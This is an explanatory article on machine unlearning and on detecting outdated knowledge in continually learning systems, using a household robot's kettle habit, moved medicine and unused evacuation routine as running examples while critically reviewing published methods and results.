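# Removing Unsafe or Outdated Knowledge from Systems That Keep Learning

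## What it means for a learning system to drop knowledge on purpose

Continual learning is training in which tasks or data arrive one after another and the model changes each time, usually without access to most of the old data. A robot that learns new chores after delivery is a continual learner, and so is a language model that its developer keeps updating. Most research on such systems is about keeping them from losing what they know. Unlearning, by contrast, means deliberately changing a trained system so that it no longer has, or no longer shows the effect of, chosen knowledge or data. Unlearning in a continual learner must also preserve the rest of its knowledge and leave it able to keep learning.

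A household robot has worked in one home for a year. It learned that the resident keeps medicine in the bathroom cabinet, but the resident has since moved it to a kitchen drawer. From a few demonstrations, the robot learned to carry the kettle fast and tilted forward, which is harmless when the kettle is empty but can scald someone when it is full. It also learned an evacuation routine (unlock the front door, lead the resident outside) that it has never used. The robot needs to correct the medicine's location, drop its way of carrying a full kettle, and keep the evacuation routine, even though that routine would look like its most disposable knowledge in a log of its daily work.

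### Losing knowledge by accident, and preventing it

Neural networks lose knowledge easily. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on a new task changes many of the same weights used for an old one, so performance on the old task can collapse. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in the early days of neural networks, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023).

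Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on physical robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They used vision-language-action models, which are built on a model of images and text, as the robot's policy, the learned function that turns a camera image and an instruction into actions. Policies trained separately on each of five single-arm tasks averaged 86.9 points out of 100. A single policy trained on the same five tasks in sequence averaged 31.4 at the end, with scores of 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second.

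Simulation studies, including *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), have found much less forgetting. Zhu and colleagues think such studies overestimate how well the models retain skills. Simulated tasks resemble one another and often overlap with the pretraining data, and some evaluations computed statistics over the whole task stream in advance, which leaked information about later tasks into training. If pretraining preserves skills while a model learns a series of new tasks, it will probably also preserve skills that someone wants to remove.

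Methods against forgetting fall into three families, which Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith describe in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025). Penalty methods make it costly for training to move the weights. In the simplest version the system learns task $t$ by minimising

$$\text{loss on the new data} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $w_{t-1}$ stands for the weights before the task began and $\lambda$ sets how hard to hold on to them. More refined versions penalise changes more heavily in weights that mattered to earlier tasks.

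Replay methods keep a small store of old examples, called the replay buffer, and mix them into later training. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, replay raised the average over the five tasks from 31.4 to 97.2. A buffer with 2 percent of the recorded episodes reduced the average loss on old tasks to about zero, while one with 0.2 percent left a loss of about nine points.

The remaining family of methods gives each task its own part of a network, or its own network, so that new training cannot change old skills. The drawback is that the model grows with every task and shares less between tasks. Robot builders use both replay and separate parts, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

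Protecting old knowledge can reduce a model's plasticity, its remaining capacity to change under further training. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) treats both catastrophic forgetting and the failure to take in useful new information as obstacles. It defines a good continual learner as one that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future with fixed computing resources, so forgetting information that never becomes relevant again is not catastrophic. In one of the paper's simulations, according to Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, an agent with room for 1,000 past examples did as well on tasks that never returned as an agent with room for a million. Wang and colleagues add that outdated knowledge can hinder new learning, an effect known as negative transfer.

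This is a good argument for dropping what the robot knows about the bathroom cabinet, but it is dangerous if applied carelessly to the evacuation routine. The decision should depend on whether the information will matter in future, and if there has not yet been a fire, the robot's history won't show that it needs the routine.

The owner also can't just wait for the kettle habit to fade. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, point out that a user may want the removal at once, and that a faded task can still leave signs that the system once learned it. Fading can also erase useful knowledge, since the unused evacuation routine is at least as likely to fade as a habit that the robot practises every morning. The usual protections against forgetting preserve the kettle habit too. A penalty on weight change holds unsafe habits in place along with safe ones,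 and if a buffer contains the kettle demonstrations, the robot relearns them in every round of training.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

The forget set, $D_f$, contains examples of what the system should lose, and the retain set, $D_r$, contains examples of what it must keep. It also helps to define a boundary set of examples that are close to the forget set but that the system must still handle correctly after the removal. For the kettle, the forget set contains episodes of fast, tilted carrying with a full kettle. The boundary set includes carrying a full saucepan, carrying the kettle slowly and upright, and pouring.

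Exact unlearning leaves the system as if it had never used the deleted data. Liu and colleagues state this in terms of probability, since training involves chance and the same data can yield many different models. Let $A(D)$ be the distribution of models that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from data $D$, and let $R$ be the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and every forget set within it,

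$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D_r).$$

Liu and colleagues note that a system can meet this condition by ignoring its training data altogether, so the definition is useful only if the system must also perform well on the retain set.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate retraining without the removed data, but it doesn't guarantee that every trace is gone. Some versions limit how far they fall short. In certified unlearning, the chance that the released model lands in any given region of possible weights may differ from the retrained model's chance by no more than a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small $\delta$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer can hardly tell the two models apart. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) extends this bound to continual learners and notes that earlier experimental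 methods for that setting did not meet it.

All of these definitions use a model retrained without the deleted data as their reference point. For a continual learner, the retraining method must be specified, because the order of tasks affects the result. Hu and colleagues rerun the same continual procedure over the remaining tasks. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model trained on all the remaining data at once, and treats it as the optimum. The rerun seems the fairer comparison for judging a removal, since it includes the ordinary forgetting that would have happened anyway. Joint training also does not always give better results. In the single-arm tests of Zhu and colleagues, it scored 82.6, while replay scored 97.2 with the same computing budget.

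A continual learner can seldom produce either reference. Retraining needs the old data, and by the time a removal request arrives, the system has deleted most of it to save storage or protect privacy. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) describes a surgical robot that learns from one surgeon after another and must remove a patient's influence months later. By then, several later tasks may have reused the weights that the patient's data shaped. Even a developer who kept all the data would have to retrain the system for each request.

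Hu and colleagues show why unlearning is harder in a system that retains knowledge well. Their measure of error on the retained tasks is the sum of the error from continual learning, relative to the best possible model, and the error that unlearning adds because its result differs from the retrained model. A strong penalty on weight change can reduce the first error but increase the second, because it also preserves the deleted task's influence.

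The retrained model is also an imperfect ideal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the common label "gold standard" in quotation marks and gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a robot trained without the kettle demonstrations might still tilt a full kettle because it learned to hurry with other objects.

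### A stream of requests

In a working system, new lessons and removals arrive mixed together. Adhikari and colleagues describe the whole history as a sequence of requests, each with an instruction (learn or unlearn), a task label and a dataset. The dataset is empty when the instruction is to unlearn, since the system no longer has the task's data. For the robot, part of the stream might read:

- learn, evacuation routine, demonstrations
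- learn, carrying the kettle, demonstrations
- learn, folding laundry, demonstrations
- unlearn, carrying the kettle, no data

Liu and colleagues use a richer set of instructions: learn permanently, learn temporarily, or forget. Their method keeps an isolated copy of the network for each temporary task. One of their test streams has eight requests, including requests to learn tasks 2 and 5 temporarily and later to forget both. The reference model for that stream is trained on a stream of four requests in which tasks 2 and 5 never appear.

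The empty dataset is the strictest assumption, and Vahedifar and colleagues relax it by having the user supply the forget set and a small part of the retain set. The task label is also an idealisation. The owner wants the robot to keep carrying kettles, but not in that way, so only part of the task should be removed. Huang and colleagues address part of this gap by allowing requests for single classes or individual examples that cut across tasks.

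Requests can also interfere with one another. *ICCU* (2026), which studies language models, assumes that an operator collects requests and handles them in periodic rounds. It requires that the order of requests not affect the final behaviour and that a new removal not undo an earlier one. Relapse is the return of removed knowledge during later learning or removals, and the three-part request has no field for preventing it.

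### Unsafe, obsolete and private knowledge

Someone who asks for a removal usually has one of three reasons, and each calls for a different result.

If the knowledge is unsafe, the aim is to prevent a behaviour. The robot must not rush a full kettle across the room, whoever gives the instruction and however they phrase it. Deleting the demonstrations may not prevent this. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can rebuild a deleted capability from harmless knowledge that it keeps, for instance by combining ordinary chemistry into a synthesis route. The robot seems to have a similar problem, since it needs grasping, tilting and fast movement for other chores. But knowledge left in the weights does no physical harm if it can never affect the motors. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing what training data left in the model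 from suppressing what the model outputs. For safety, suppression might be enough if it held under every condition.

Obsolete knowledge needs a corrected answer, so a model retrained without the old data is a poor guide to how the system should behave. If an object has moved from the bathroom cabinet to the kitchen drawer, a robot with no record of the old location still has no information about the new one. If it falls back on what is typical of homes, it may well choose the bathroom cabinet anyway. Some privacy laws, such as Virginia's, give people a right to have their data corrected as well as deleted. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet the right to correction by replacing the wrong data with correct data and retraining.

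Deleting private knowledge must leave no trace of it. Liu and colleagues imagine a person who teaches a service robot to help with a medical treatment, recovers, and does not want a visiting friend to find any sign of it. Making the robot bad at the task would not hide the treatment, because conspicuously poor performance would suggest that something had been deleted. They tested an earlier method that lowers accuracy on the deleted task. They compared its outputs on that task with those of models that had never learned it. On three of four image benchmarks, the difference always exceeded the spread among the never-taught models. On the fourth, it stayed within that spread in 48 percent of comparisons.

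Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data rather than a broad ability. That makes the target easier to define, but in a continual learner privacy also sets the strictest standard, because neither blocking an output nor correcting a record is enough to meet it.

### Where a robot's knowledge sits

The difficulty of a removal depends heavily on where the knowledge is. A household robot can have all of these stores:

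| Store | What it holds | In the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Map and event memory | Records of objects, places and past events, outside the weights | "Medicine: bathroom cabinet" |
| Skill library | Reusable behaviours that the robot can call up | The evacuation routine |
| Replay buffer | Recorded examples for later training | The kettle demonstrations |
| Adapters | Small sets of added weights on top of a frozen model | Folding laundry, learned after delivery |
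| Shared weights | What the policy uses across many tasks | Grasping, and the habit of hurrying with a kettle |

Explicit records are the easiest to change. When a book moves from the bed to the desk, the memory system in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) replaces the old location with the new one, and a separate event memory keeps past actions and corrections in order. The medicine record could work the same way. Wrong records can misdirect robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions a robot that went to a water fountain when someone asked for a soda machine, because a stored caption had labelled the fountain a "silver machine".

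Even outside the weights, one fact may be stored in several places. The navigation system *NavHarness* (2026) spreads a robot's long-term knowledge of a house over maps, place records, text notes and archives of experience. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes an event memory for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 that gives each memory a default lifetime and, when that expires, uses a language model to judge whether the memory is still relevant. This cut memory size by 45 percent while maintaining question-answering accuracy. The memory is a tree with summaries above details, and the summaries can remain after the details are deleted. This helps the robot answer questions about last month, but the summaries may also retain private information from the deleted details.

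Knowledge stored in weights has no separate entries to edit. Adapters come closest, since training changes only the added weights and leaves the pretrained model frozen. However, *RIFAR* (2026) cautions that updating few weights does not by itself guarantee that old skills survive. When weights are shared, Vahedifar and colleagues locate the conflict between keeping and removing knowledge in individual weights, since the same weight may support both something the owner wants to keep and something the owner wants to remove.

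The medicine location can be in several of these stores at once. Correcting the map doesn't change the event log, which is still full of successful trips to the bathroom. If the replay buffer holds recordings of those trips, the next round of training will reuse them, and the policy may keep sending the system to the bathroom even though the map is correct.

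## Finding knowledge that has gone out of date

A robot can often find a wrong entry in its map by looking, as when the map puts the medicine in the bathroom cabinet but the camera shows an empty shelf. The other stores can't be checked so simply. An event log of forty trips to the bathroom stays accurate after the medicine is moved, because the robot did make those trips. A skill works or fails rather than being true or false. Knowledge in shared weights is not stored as entries that anyone could compare with the world. For these stores, researchers rely on indirect signs such as age, disuse, rising failure rates and interference with new learning.

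### Event memory

In H²-EMV, the event memory that Bärmann and colleagues built for the ARMAR-7 robot, every memory is temporary unless the system finds a reason to keep it. The lowest level of the memory tree holds snapshots of what the robot sensed, each with the objects it detected. Higher levels summarize single events (grasping a cup), then goals (bringing someone a drink), and then longer stretches such as a day. A language model builds these upper levels while the robot works, deciding whether to add each new node to the current group or start another. A separate step stops the model from joining events across a long gap, such as a night with the robot switched off.

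Each node $n$ gets an expiry time when the system creates it:

$$\tau_n = t_{\text{end}} + \Delta t_\ell \cdot \gamma_\ell.$$

Here $t_{\text{end}}$ is when the events in the node ended, and $\Delta t_\ell$ is the default lifetime for level $\ell$ of the tree, for example 15 minutes for raw observations and a day for goals. The factor $\gamma_\ell$ is 1 on the lower levels and doubles with each level above them, so broad summaries last longer.

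After a node expires, a language model reads the node, its parent node and a list of relevance rules written in ordinary language. The model returns a number $\alpha$, and the system moves the expiry time to $\tau_n + \alpha\,\Delta t_\ell$. If the new time has also passed, the system deletes the node. The model can also return "inf", which keeps the node indefinitely.

If the robot finished fetching the medicine at 6 pm on Monday, the goal summary expires at 6 pm on Tuesday. A score of 3 extends it to 6 pm on Friday, when the model judges it again. A score of 0.1 extends it only to 8:24 pm on Tuesday, so a check at midnight deletes it. A summary never expires before the details beneath it. A deleted node leaves a placeholder with its time range and the first line of its summary. That line is available to the model that writes summaries but not to the question-answering model.

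The rules come from user feedback. When someone asks about a deleted detail, the robot says it has forgotten, and the person can reply that it should remember such things. A language model then adds, rewrites or removes rules. The new rules affect both later summaries and later deletions. In some cases the system generalised sensibly, for instance from one object to "valuable items".

Bärmann and colleagues tested this in two rounds. They joined simulated recordings of household tasks into histories of 5 or 25 episodes and asked about an event after its details had passed their default lifetime. They then gave feedback of the form "You should always remember X", and later asked about a similar event. The percentages of fully correct answers were:

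| Version | 5 episodes, first round | 5 episodes, second round | 25 episodes, first round | 25 episodes, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20 | 34 | 14 | 20 |
| Forgetting without learned rules | 20 | 14 | 24 | 22 |
| Forgetting by age alone | 18 | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| No forgetting | 48 | 28 | 26 | 22 |

The paper's reported 70 percent improvement is the rise from 20 to 34. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests about 50 questions a round, so the improvement may amount to seven more correct answers. In the first round, the full system was right roughly half as often as the version that never forgets, because it deletes first and learns from complaints afterwards. On the longer histories, the version without learned rules did better overall than the full system, answering 23 percent of questions correctly compared with 17 percent.

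The paper's reported reductions of 45 percent in memory and 35 percent in computing per query match a comparison in the five-episode test with an older design, which forgets nothing and builds its whole tree when a question arrives. The full system ended with 52 summary nodes, against 95 for the older design, and used 9,400 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per query, against 14,600. But it answered 34 percent of second-round questions correctly, against 44 percent for the older design. The claim that accuracy holds up is fair only against the version that builds its tree as events happen, and only after feedback. Forgetting itself used about 153,000 tokens in this test, though the robot can do that work at night.

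The results on real recordings are more encouraging. In 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 doing household tasks, giving demonstrations and talking with people, only the full system clearly improved between rounds. The versions that kept everything got worse as their memories filled up, and by the second round the full system had overtaken the one that built its tree the same way but never forgot. In most of the full system's remaining errors, the answer was in the tree but the system didn't find it. Bärmann and colleagues then ran the memory live on the robot for several weeks. Updates lagged behind events by 47 seconds on average and 7.2 minutes at worst.

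All of this measures whether people will ask about a memory again, not whether the memory is still correct. The testers gave their feedback whether or not the first answer had been right, so the system in effect learned to keep whatever people had asked about. If a resident often asks for the medicine, the robot will probably learn to remember where the medicine is. It would then keep every recorded trip to the bathroom cabinet for longer, including those from before the move.

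The evacuation routine has the opposite problem because nobody asks about it. The record of learning it lasts about a day unless the language model uses its general knowledge to decide to keep it. The owner could also preserve the record by correcting the rules, which are written in plain text. Bärmann and colleagues caution that the language model may invent rules or delete them by mistake, and that people in one household may disagree about what matters.

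### Skill libraries

A skill leaves a record of use, so a system can judge it by results. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning*, give an explicit rule for doing so. Their agent answers questions about the positions of objects in images by calling tools such as object detectors. It builds up a library of reusable procedures as it goes, and reviews the library after every 20 questions. It deletes an entry $z$ when

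$$\big[\,n(z) \ge n_{\min} \;\text{and}\; \mathrm{ER}(z) > w(z)\,\rho\,\big] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{Age}(z) > w(z)\,T.$$

Here $n$ is the number of uses, $\mathrm{ER}$ is the share of uses that ended in an execution error or failed a built-in check, and $\mathrm{Age}$ is the number of episodes since the last use. The settings are $n_{\min}=5$, $\rho=0.4$ and $T=100$. The factor $w$ gives established entries some protection:

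$$w(z) = 1 + 0.5\,\frac{\text{episodes since } z \text{ was added}}{1 + \text{episodes since } z \text{ was added}}.$$

It reaches 1.45 after ten episodes and levels off at 1.5, so in practice the system removes an established skill when about 60 percent of its uses have failed or when 150 episodes pass without a use.

Imagine that the household robot applies this rule, counting each chore as an episode, to three skills that it learned at least 400 chores ago:

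| Skill | Uses | Failures | Chores since last use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the old fridge, which the owner has replaced | 20 | 14 (70%) | 2 | Deleted, correctly |
| Carrying a full kettle fast and tilted | 300 | 3 (1%) | 1 | Kept, although unsafe |
| Evacuation routine | 0 | none | 400 | Deleted, although needed |

The rule removes the fridge skill because its 70 percent failure rate is above the limit. It keeps the kettle skill because the kettle nearly always reaches the table, and the rule counts only failures that a check can detect. The evacuation routine has no failures, but it has gone unused for more than 150 chores.

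Even in the fridge case, the robot deletes the outdated skill quickly only if it has used the skill few times, because the error rate covers every use since the robot learned it. If the skill had worked 38 times out of 40 before the owner bought a new fridge, it would then have to fail about 55 times in a row before the robot deleted it.

Tian and colleagues compared their full system with one whose library stayed frozen. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 60.3 percent with an evolving library and 54.2 percent with a frozen one. Freezing the library stops additions and repairs as well as deletions, so the comparison can't show how much pruning contributed. It also hardly tests the idle limit. Each benchmark run had about 200 questions, so an established entry could reach 150 idle episodes only if it was last used in the first quarter of the run. The library's few starting skills are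 exempt from retirement for poor results, and a robot's owner could exempt emergency routines in the same way.

Two related systems work with skills written as text for language-model agents that are still in training. These skills often become obsolete because the agent has outgrown them, even though the world has stayed the same. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves each skill through four states: trial, active, stable and retired. A skill becomes active after enough uses and stable once its success rate is high enough. If the rate later falls, the skill must return to active before the system can retire it. For active skills with middling results, a language model studies recent failures and writes improved versions.

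Ge and colleagues also published records of 318 retirements. Of the retired skills, 57.2 percent had once been stable, a pattern they call delayed obsolescence. On average, a retired skill's success rate had peaked at 0.67 and then fallen by 0.28. A good past record evidently does little to protect a skill from going out of date. The intermediate step should protect good skills from brief dips, but demotion comes before retirement in each review, so a skill can go from stable to retired in a single review.

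The success rate in this system is also a rough measure of a skill's worth. Every skill that the agent retrieves for an episode gets credit for the outcome. A useless skill looks good if the agent keeps retrieving it alongside a useful one, and a useful skill looks bad if it mostly comes up on hard tasks. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by experiment. Their system, TrackRL, attempts each training task several times and withholds each selected skill at random from some of the attempts. The difference in success,

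$$d = \frac{\text{successes with the skill}}{\text{attempts with it}} - \frac{\text{successes without it}}{\text{attempts without it}},$$

estimates what the skill contributes. If three of four attempts succeed with a skill and one of four without it, $d$ is 0.5. TrackRL averages these differences over many tasks into a utility score. Larger and better balanced groups count for more, and older results gradually lose weight. That last feature would help with the fridge, because a long good record would fade instead of burying the recent failures.

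TrackRL separately tracks mastery, the agent's success rate when it has to work without the skill. If the utility is below zero even at the top of its error margin, the system classes the skill as harmful and removes it permanently. If the utility is zero or less and mastery is high even at the bottom of its margin, the system retires the skill because the agent no longer needs it. To count as high, mastery must also match the agent's success rate on similar tasks with no such skills at all, so that success on an easy task isn't counted as expertise. If the agent later loses the ability, its new failures can lead the system to write the skill again.

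Retiring a skill in this sense is nearly the opposite of unlearning it. TrackRL drops the written skill because the knowledge has moved into the agent's weights, where it is much harder to remove. An owner who saw the kettle skill listed as retired might think the robot could no longer do it, when the robot had learned it thoroughly.

TrackRL permanently bans harmful skills, which comes closer to what an owner would want. It rejects any new skill whose text is too similar to that of a skill it removed as harmful. This should keep out reworded copies of a bad skill, but it could also keep out a corrected version, since instructions for carrying a kettle safely will read much like instructions for carrying it unsafely.

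The systems also differ sharply in how they treat unused skills. TrackRL and SKILLFORGE require a minimum amount of evidence before they drop a skill, so an evacuation routine with no record of use stays in the library indefinitely. Tian and colleagues' rule removes it after 150 chores. For a home robot, the first policy seems clearly better. The library slowly fills with untested skills, but that is a fairly minor problem compared with a missing evacuation routine.

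### Learned weights

When knowledge is stored in shared weights, there is no record of each piece's use, so researchers look for negative transfer instead. In the strict sense, negative transfer occurs when a system that starts from its old weights learns a new task worse than one that starts from random weights. *Reset & Distill* (2024) reports it in policies trained on three simulated robot-arm tasks in a row (sweeping an object into a hole, pushing one around a wall, closing a window), and remedies for lost plasticity did not fully fix the failures. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that putting retention first can slow adaptation in a changing environment. In their analysis, old knowledge gives a useful head start on a short task, but beyond a critical task duration, the harm from the bias it leaves behind outweighs the benefit of the head start.

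The strict definition suggests an obvious test, which is to train a second network from scratch and compare. A working robot can rarely afford that for every new chore. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, found a cheaper substitute. Their starting point is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty method of the kind that protects important weights most. AFEC adds a second pull:

$$\text{loss on the new task} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\big[\lambda\,F^{\text{old}}_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^{\text{old}}_i)^2 + \mu\,F^{\text{new}}_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^{\text{new}}_i)^2\big].$$

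The $\lambda$ term pulls the weights $\theta$ toward $\theta^{\text{old}}$, their values after the old task. The $\mu$ term pulls $\theta$ toward $\theta^{\text{new}}$, which the system gets by first training a temporary set of weights on the new task without any pull toward the old one. The $F$ terms estimate each weight's importance using Fisher information.

The strength of the new pull, $\mu$, depends on a forgetting factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system keeps everything from the old task, and near 1 it discards everything. In principle, the best $\beta$ is the one that makes the new task's training data most probable, and a search over candidate values can find it. This $\beta$ can serve as a crude detector of outdated knowledge, since a high value means that the old knowledge as a whole interferes with the new task, but it can't show which part is responsible.

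To create a clear conflict between two tasks, the AFEC experiments arranged ten classes of image around a circle and trained a network to predict each image's angle, then rearranged the classes for the second task. With ResNet10, a standard network, accuracy over the two tasks was 60.7 percent without any protection, 71.9 percent with EWC and 75.7 percent with AFEC. A further test used a rotated version of the first arrangement, which should favour a network that had preserved the original faithfully. EWC scored 85.0 percent on this test, slightly below the 85.7 percent without protection, while AFEC scored 87.8 percent.

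In *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe refresh learning, in which a system unlearns its current data and then learns them again, without trying to detect what is out of date. They argue that outdated information can otherwise take up a network's capacity. Their analysis shows that the procedure approximately steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss and networks tend to do better on new data. This is a sensible reason to expect higher accuracy, but it applies whether or not anything in the network was out of date.

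DEDUCE combines these ideas and explicitly decides when to unlearn. *Detect, Decide, Unlearn* (Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh, 2026) describes two alternative tests for negative transfer. It also describes a local module that unlearns interfering knowledge before the system learns a new task, and a global module that periodically frees capacity. The paper reports average gains of up to 4.55 percent over earlier methods. The explanation below of how DEDUCE works is based on a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes.

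One test, the transferability bound, estimates how large the error on the new task should be at most if old knowledge transfers normally:

$$E_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \hat{E}_{\text{old}} + |1-2\hat{\epsilon}| + c\,|\mathrm{LEEP}|.$$

$\hat{E}_{\text{old}}$ is the error on old tasks. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the error of a small classifier trained to distinguish old examples from new ones, so the middle term grows as the tasks become easier to tell apart. LEEP measures how well the old model's predicted labels correspond to the new task's labels, and $c$ is a scaling constant. If the actual error exceeds the bound, DEDUCE starts local unlearning. For example, with an old error of 0.10, a classifier error of 0.40 and a last term of 0.15, the bound is 0.45, so an actual error of 0.55 would trigger unlearning.

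This test seems weakest where conflict is most likely. When two tasks look completely different, the classifier makes no errors and the middle term is 1. The error on the new task, if measured as a fraction between 0 and 1, then can't exceed the bound, however badly the old knowledge interferes.

The other test compares gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights. DEDUCE computes one gradient from old examples in the replay buffer and another from the new batch, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. If it is at or below a tolerance between $-1$ and 0, the system unlearns. This test works on single batches, whereas the bound needs a full pass over the new task's data.

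The gradient test looks promising for the moved medicine, because recordings of trips to the bathroom and new demonstrations at the kitchen drawer push the policy in opposite directions, and the conflict shows up immediately. Two pieces of knowledge can also conflict when both are current. Learning to carry a full kettle slowly may interfere with the habit of carrying laundry quickly only because the two share weights, even though the owner wants to keep both.

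There is also direct evidence against using gradient conflict as a signal. *ForkMerge* (2023) studied networks that learn a main task and a helper task together, and found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. Training on tasks one after another may behave differently, but this result makes it risky to assume that conflicting gradients indicate bad knowledge.

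When a test fires, the local module minimises

$$-L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{k}\rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new batch, so the minus sign makes the network temporarily worse on that batch. The second term keeps the weights near $\theta^k$, their values after training on the current task's earlier batches. The system scales each change by the inverse of the weight's Fisher importance, so weights that matter little to old tasks change the most. It then learns the batch normally.

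DEDUCE works without a forget set. When it detects interference, it loosens the weights that its importance estimate rates as expendable. That may be enough to raise accuracy, but an owner could not find out afterwards what the robot had lost. If the old data contain only a few evacuation examples, the weights that only the evacuation routine needs may be rated unimportant and be among the first to change.

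The global module scores each neuron by its recent activity and the size of its outgoing weights, multiplied by a factor for its past importance. It then resets a small share of the lowest-scoring neurons. The past-importance factor gives some protection to rare knowledge held in neurons that seldom fire but were once important.

DEDUCE was tested only on image classifiers. Added to a strong replay method called DER++, it raised accuracy from 36.8 to 39.8 percent on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 15.6 to 22.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, local unlearning alone gave 16.6 percent and resets alone gave 16.3, so most of the gain came from using the two together. DEDUCE also raised the accuracy of a weak baseline called HAL from 11.6 to 24.8 percent on CIFAR-100.

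The gradient test generally gave better results than the bound, and the best tolerance was 0, the setting that triggers unlearning most often. These results are equally consistent with the test finding real interference and with a little unlearning helping almost whenever it runs, as refresh learning would suggest. DEDUCE does improve accuracy, but the gains are weak evidence that it can tell outdated knowledge from current knowledge.

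A system can also avoid interference without erasing anything. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) predicts which earlier tasks would harm a new one and uses only the others. For knowledge that is merely unhelpful at the moment, this looks safer than unlearning, since the system can use it again when circumstances change.

### Unused or obsolete

Disuse is stronger evidence that a skill is out of date when the skill would normally be used often. If a skill is still needed and each chore has an independent chance $q$ of calling for it, the chance that it goes unused for $n$ chores in a row is $(1-q)^n$. For a skill that one chore in ten calls for, the chance of going unused for 150 chores is about one in seven million, so disuse that long almost certainly means that something has changed. The chance is 47 percent for a skill that one chore in 200 calls for. For an emergency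 routine that one chore in 20,000 calls for, it is over 99 percent, so disuse is almost no evidence that the routine is out of date.

A single idle limit for a whole library is therefore a poor design. The limit should at least depend on how often the robot used each skill before. The log can't show how often a never-used routine is likely to be needed, so a person who knows what the routine is for has to supply that information. They can do this with a written relevance rule or an exemption like the one for Tian and colleagues' starting skills.

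Disuse can also hide the fact that a routine has gone out of date. If the owner fits a new lock on the front door, the evacuation routine stops working, but the log shows no failure because nobody runs it. Under the minimum-evidence rules of TrackRL and SKILLFORGE, the robot would keep the broken version indefinitely. An occasional fire drill would reveal the problem and give the robot some evidence that the routine is worth keeping.

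Success rates can also fall because of a sensor fault. A smeared camera lens makes the robot fail at many chores, though nothing is wrong with its skills. Under Tian and colleagues' rule, an established skill that had worked on each of its first four uses would be up for deletion after six failures in a row. The fridge skill, with its 38 successes, would easily survive the same six failures. A sensor fault would therefore tend to remove rarely used skills and spare frequently used ones, regardless of which were out of date.

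The pattern of failures can help distinguish outdated knowledge from a faulty sensor. A new fridge affects one or two skills, while a dirty lens affects everything that depends on the camera. If many unrelated skills start failing at the same time, the robot should check its sensors and suspend deletions.

TrackRL's random withholding also gives some protection here. A fault lowers success both with and without the skill, so the difference shrinks toward zero but doesn't turn negative, and the skill does not look harmful. Mastery falls too, so the skill does not look redundant. But the method needs many attempts at the same task with the skill sometimes withheld, which is easy in simulation but unacceptable when evacuating people from a real fire.

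Temporary changes are harder to recognise. Suppose a visitor's wheelchair stands in the hallway for two weeks and the robot's usual route to the kitchen fails. The drop in performance is real and limited to that skill, and a careful experiment would confirm that the skill is currently useless or harmful. But the record of successes and failures can't show that the blockage is temporary. A system that mistakenly retires the skill will recover if it can write retired skills again. TrackRL's permanent ban would be the wrong response, because the old route will soon be the best one again.

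*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies continual learners whose data drift over time. Drift requires revising old knowledge, but a detector must still predict whether the drift will last, and a system that waits for more evidence keeps acting on stale knowledge. How long to wait depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do.

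Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system has removed the right knowledge. In a run of 200 questions, losing a skill that only one question needs lowers accuracy by just half a percentage point, even if that question tests how to respond to a fire. A more useful test would include one skill that the robot needs only in the final episode, blur the camera for a while, move one object permanently and another for a few days, and then check which skills the robot still has.

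Until detectors pass such tests, they are best used to choose what to check. The robot can then open the cabinet, try the new fridge door or rehearse the evacuation, all of which give better evidence than a usage log.

None of these detectors would catch the kettle habit. The robot uses it every morning, it nearly always works, and it conflicts with nothing until someone demonstrates a safer way. The first sign of trouble is likely to be a spill, which someone then has to trace back to the demonstrations the robot learned the habit from.

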